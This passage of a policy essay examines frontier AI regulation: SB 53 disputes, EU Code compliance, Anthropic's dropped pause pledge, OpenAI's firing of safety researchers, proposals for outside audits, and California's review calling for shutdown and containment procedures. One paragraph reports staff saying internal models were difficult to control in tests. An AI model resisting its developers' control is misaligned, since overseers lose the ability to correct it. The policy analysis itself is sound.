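An early dispute showed how hard such documents are to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI told Fortune that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Whoever is right, OpenAI had written the rule itself and was explaining its meaning after the release. A regulator that reviewed frameworks in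 advance could have asked for clearer wording.

Outsiders find it even harder to measure compliance with the EU Code. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and have to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce risk. A compliance rate based on public documents would therefore reflect what companies publish more than what they do. The office has been able to fine companies only since August 2026, so its enforcement record is still short.

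Stricter rules could also limit users' access to new models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a technical report from the research institute GovAI, notes that developers have sometimes released models later in the EU and UK, or not at all. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so EU AI regulation can't be the whole explanation.

### Conduct under pressure

Scores for documents are weak evidence of how a company will behave when safety becomes expensive. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. His reasoning is reasonable, since a pause by one company might only give the lead to a less careful one. It is also the best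 argument against relying on voluntary promises, because competition is strongest when a pause would matter most. A rule that bound all the competitors would remove the reason Kaplan gave.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI says that an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of his job.

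Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. But the dispute shows a weakness of voluntary evaluation, in which the company decides what its staff may tell the evaluator. A law could give evaluators a right to specified information, so that employees could answer their questions without personal risk. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but an ordinary technical conversation with an evaluator may not look like whistleblowing.

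A month later, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies doubt that their strongest internal models can be released safely. Those models had been difficult to control in internal tests. Some of the staff believe the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

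"Many" doesn't specify what share of employees are worried, and those who speak to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But their concern is evidence regulators could not get from compute totals or user counts. It also weakens the argument that developers know best, since the people who know most about these models disagree with one another. In practice, a regulator that defers to a developer defers to whichever side the company's executives take.

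Some of the developers' record supports deferring to them. Anthropic and Meta disclosed some of their own models' break-ins. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, and in 2025 it postponed an open-weight model for further safety tests. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could repair software flaws before attackers had similar tools. Companies gain publicity from such decisions, but they also give up sales. Developers have evidently sometimes been more cautious than the law required, and rules should leave them room to do so, but they have not been consistent enough for the public to rely on their caution.

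### Trust but verify

SB 53 is meant to combine a company's expertise with an outside check. Bommasani and colleagues first outlined this "trust but verify" approach in their report for California, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains how to put it into practice. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well the safeguards work. Officials use what they learn to write better rules later.

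The Carnegie report presents this as a response to a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for better evidence, they may leave people unprotected. The need to gather evidence is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but California has so far done more to trust developers than to verify their claims. The report says the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that can fully automate AI research.

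Independent verifiers may be hard to find. One of the report's contributors has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works at the California office that receives incident reports. None of this is improper, and an agency needs people who understand the industry, but it shows how small the pool of experts is and why rules on conflicts of interest matter.

Brundage and colleagues propose outside audits of the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and the way it makes decisions about safety. They define four levels of assurance:

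- At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems.
- At level 2, they see more confidential material, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 would give greater confidence still. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither level is feasible yet.

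Stating the level would help the public, because "independently audited" could describe a week spent reading documents or months of access to staff and training records, and readers cannot tell which. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change. If a developer updates a model every week, an audit of it can go out of date faster than a compute threshold.

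Coglianese and Lazer expect private inspectors to be at least slightly more lenient than government ones, because the firms they inspect are their customers. To limit this conflict of interest among AI auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, standardizing contracts so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor, and imposing a waiting period before people move between auditor and developer. They would also create a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. These protections are worthwhile, but paying auditors from a common fund would address the conflict more directly.

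Ball's proposal would offer developers a different incentive, protection from certain lawsuits when customers misuse their models. Government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers that chose to join. Competition between the bodies could reveal which methods work, but it could also lead them to lower their standards, so government would watch for this. A company confident of winning such lawsuits would have little reason to join, and people harmed by a certified company's customers could lose a route to compensation. The proposal would suit routine misuse better than catastrophes, for which no company could pay the full damages.

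In 2026 Governor Newsom signed two California bills that help build a supply of independent AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 813, written before it became law, the bill would create a commission to develop and publish AI standards. At that time, several earlier or pending bills had proposed independent audits, but California had not yet enacted any such requirement. Even with qualified auditors available, a reluctant company will face an audit only if it is required to hire one.

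### California reconsiders

The state moved towards that second step in November 2026, when it released the review that Newsom had ordered in September. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut down their models.

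The review recommends that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards", according to the Governor of California's announcement. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Hadfield, who proposed the registry of frontier models, was one of four outside experts who advised on the review.

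These recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators would still have to decide what the baseline contains. A requirement to test every frontier model for hacking ability before using it internally would be clear enough to enforce, but a requirement to be "safe" would leave the developer to decide what counts as safe.

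The state's case for baselines is good, because the framework reviews found the same basic omissions at nearly every company. When developers could decide for themselves whether to set a limit on risk, most didn't set one. But the recommendations would require more measurement than SB 53 does. To cap AI that designs its successors, an official would have to establish how much of the design work AI is doing, and METR's researchers disagree about how much coding agents have already sped up Anthropic's work. An emergency shutdown order would also need a condition that officials can establish in hours, and it could not stop people from running copies of a model they had already downloaded.

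Regulators can set baselines and still defer to developers. Coglianese and Crum accept specific rules where the right response is well understood, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves. Developers would still need their own plans for risks that no rule anticipates. California could likewise treat its baselines as a minimum that a framework has to exceed.

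### What officials would still have to measure

A state that left every safeguard to developers would still need a criterion for which companies must write a plan. SB 53 uses compute and revenue, so deferring to developers doesn't avoid the problems with either measure.

Officials would then have to judge the developer as well as the model. Some facts about a company's conduct are fairly easy to establish:

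- whether it ran the tests it had promised before releasing a model or using it internally
- whether an outside evaluator chose the tests, and what access the evaluator had
- how many days passed between discovering an incident and reporting it
- which promises it weakened over the past year, and what reasons it gave

An auditor can check each of these against dated records. They are also easier to compare across companies than the quality of 50-page frameworks. None shows directly that a model is safe, and a company could do well on all four while missing a serious danger. The meat plants also had plans and records, but most of the plants examined in depth had not fully analysed their hazards. Regulators would need to repeat some of the tests themselves to find out whether companies with good paperwork also have good safeguards.

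A developer's record could also determine how much freedom it gets. Coglianese and Crum would impose closer monitoring, more disclosure or advance approval on AI systems with a history of problems. Officials could apply the same idea to developers, for example by requiring one that had skipped a promised test to get advance approval. They would have to treat concealment much more severely than incidents that developers report themselves, or developers would learn not to report them.

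Voters could also use this sort of record if the state published it for each company by name. Most people can understand that a company promised an outside test and released the model without one, even though few can judge whether its threshold for dangerous biological knowledge is set correctly.
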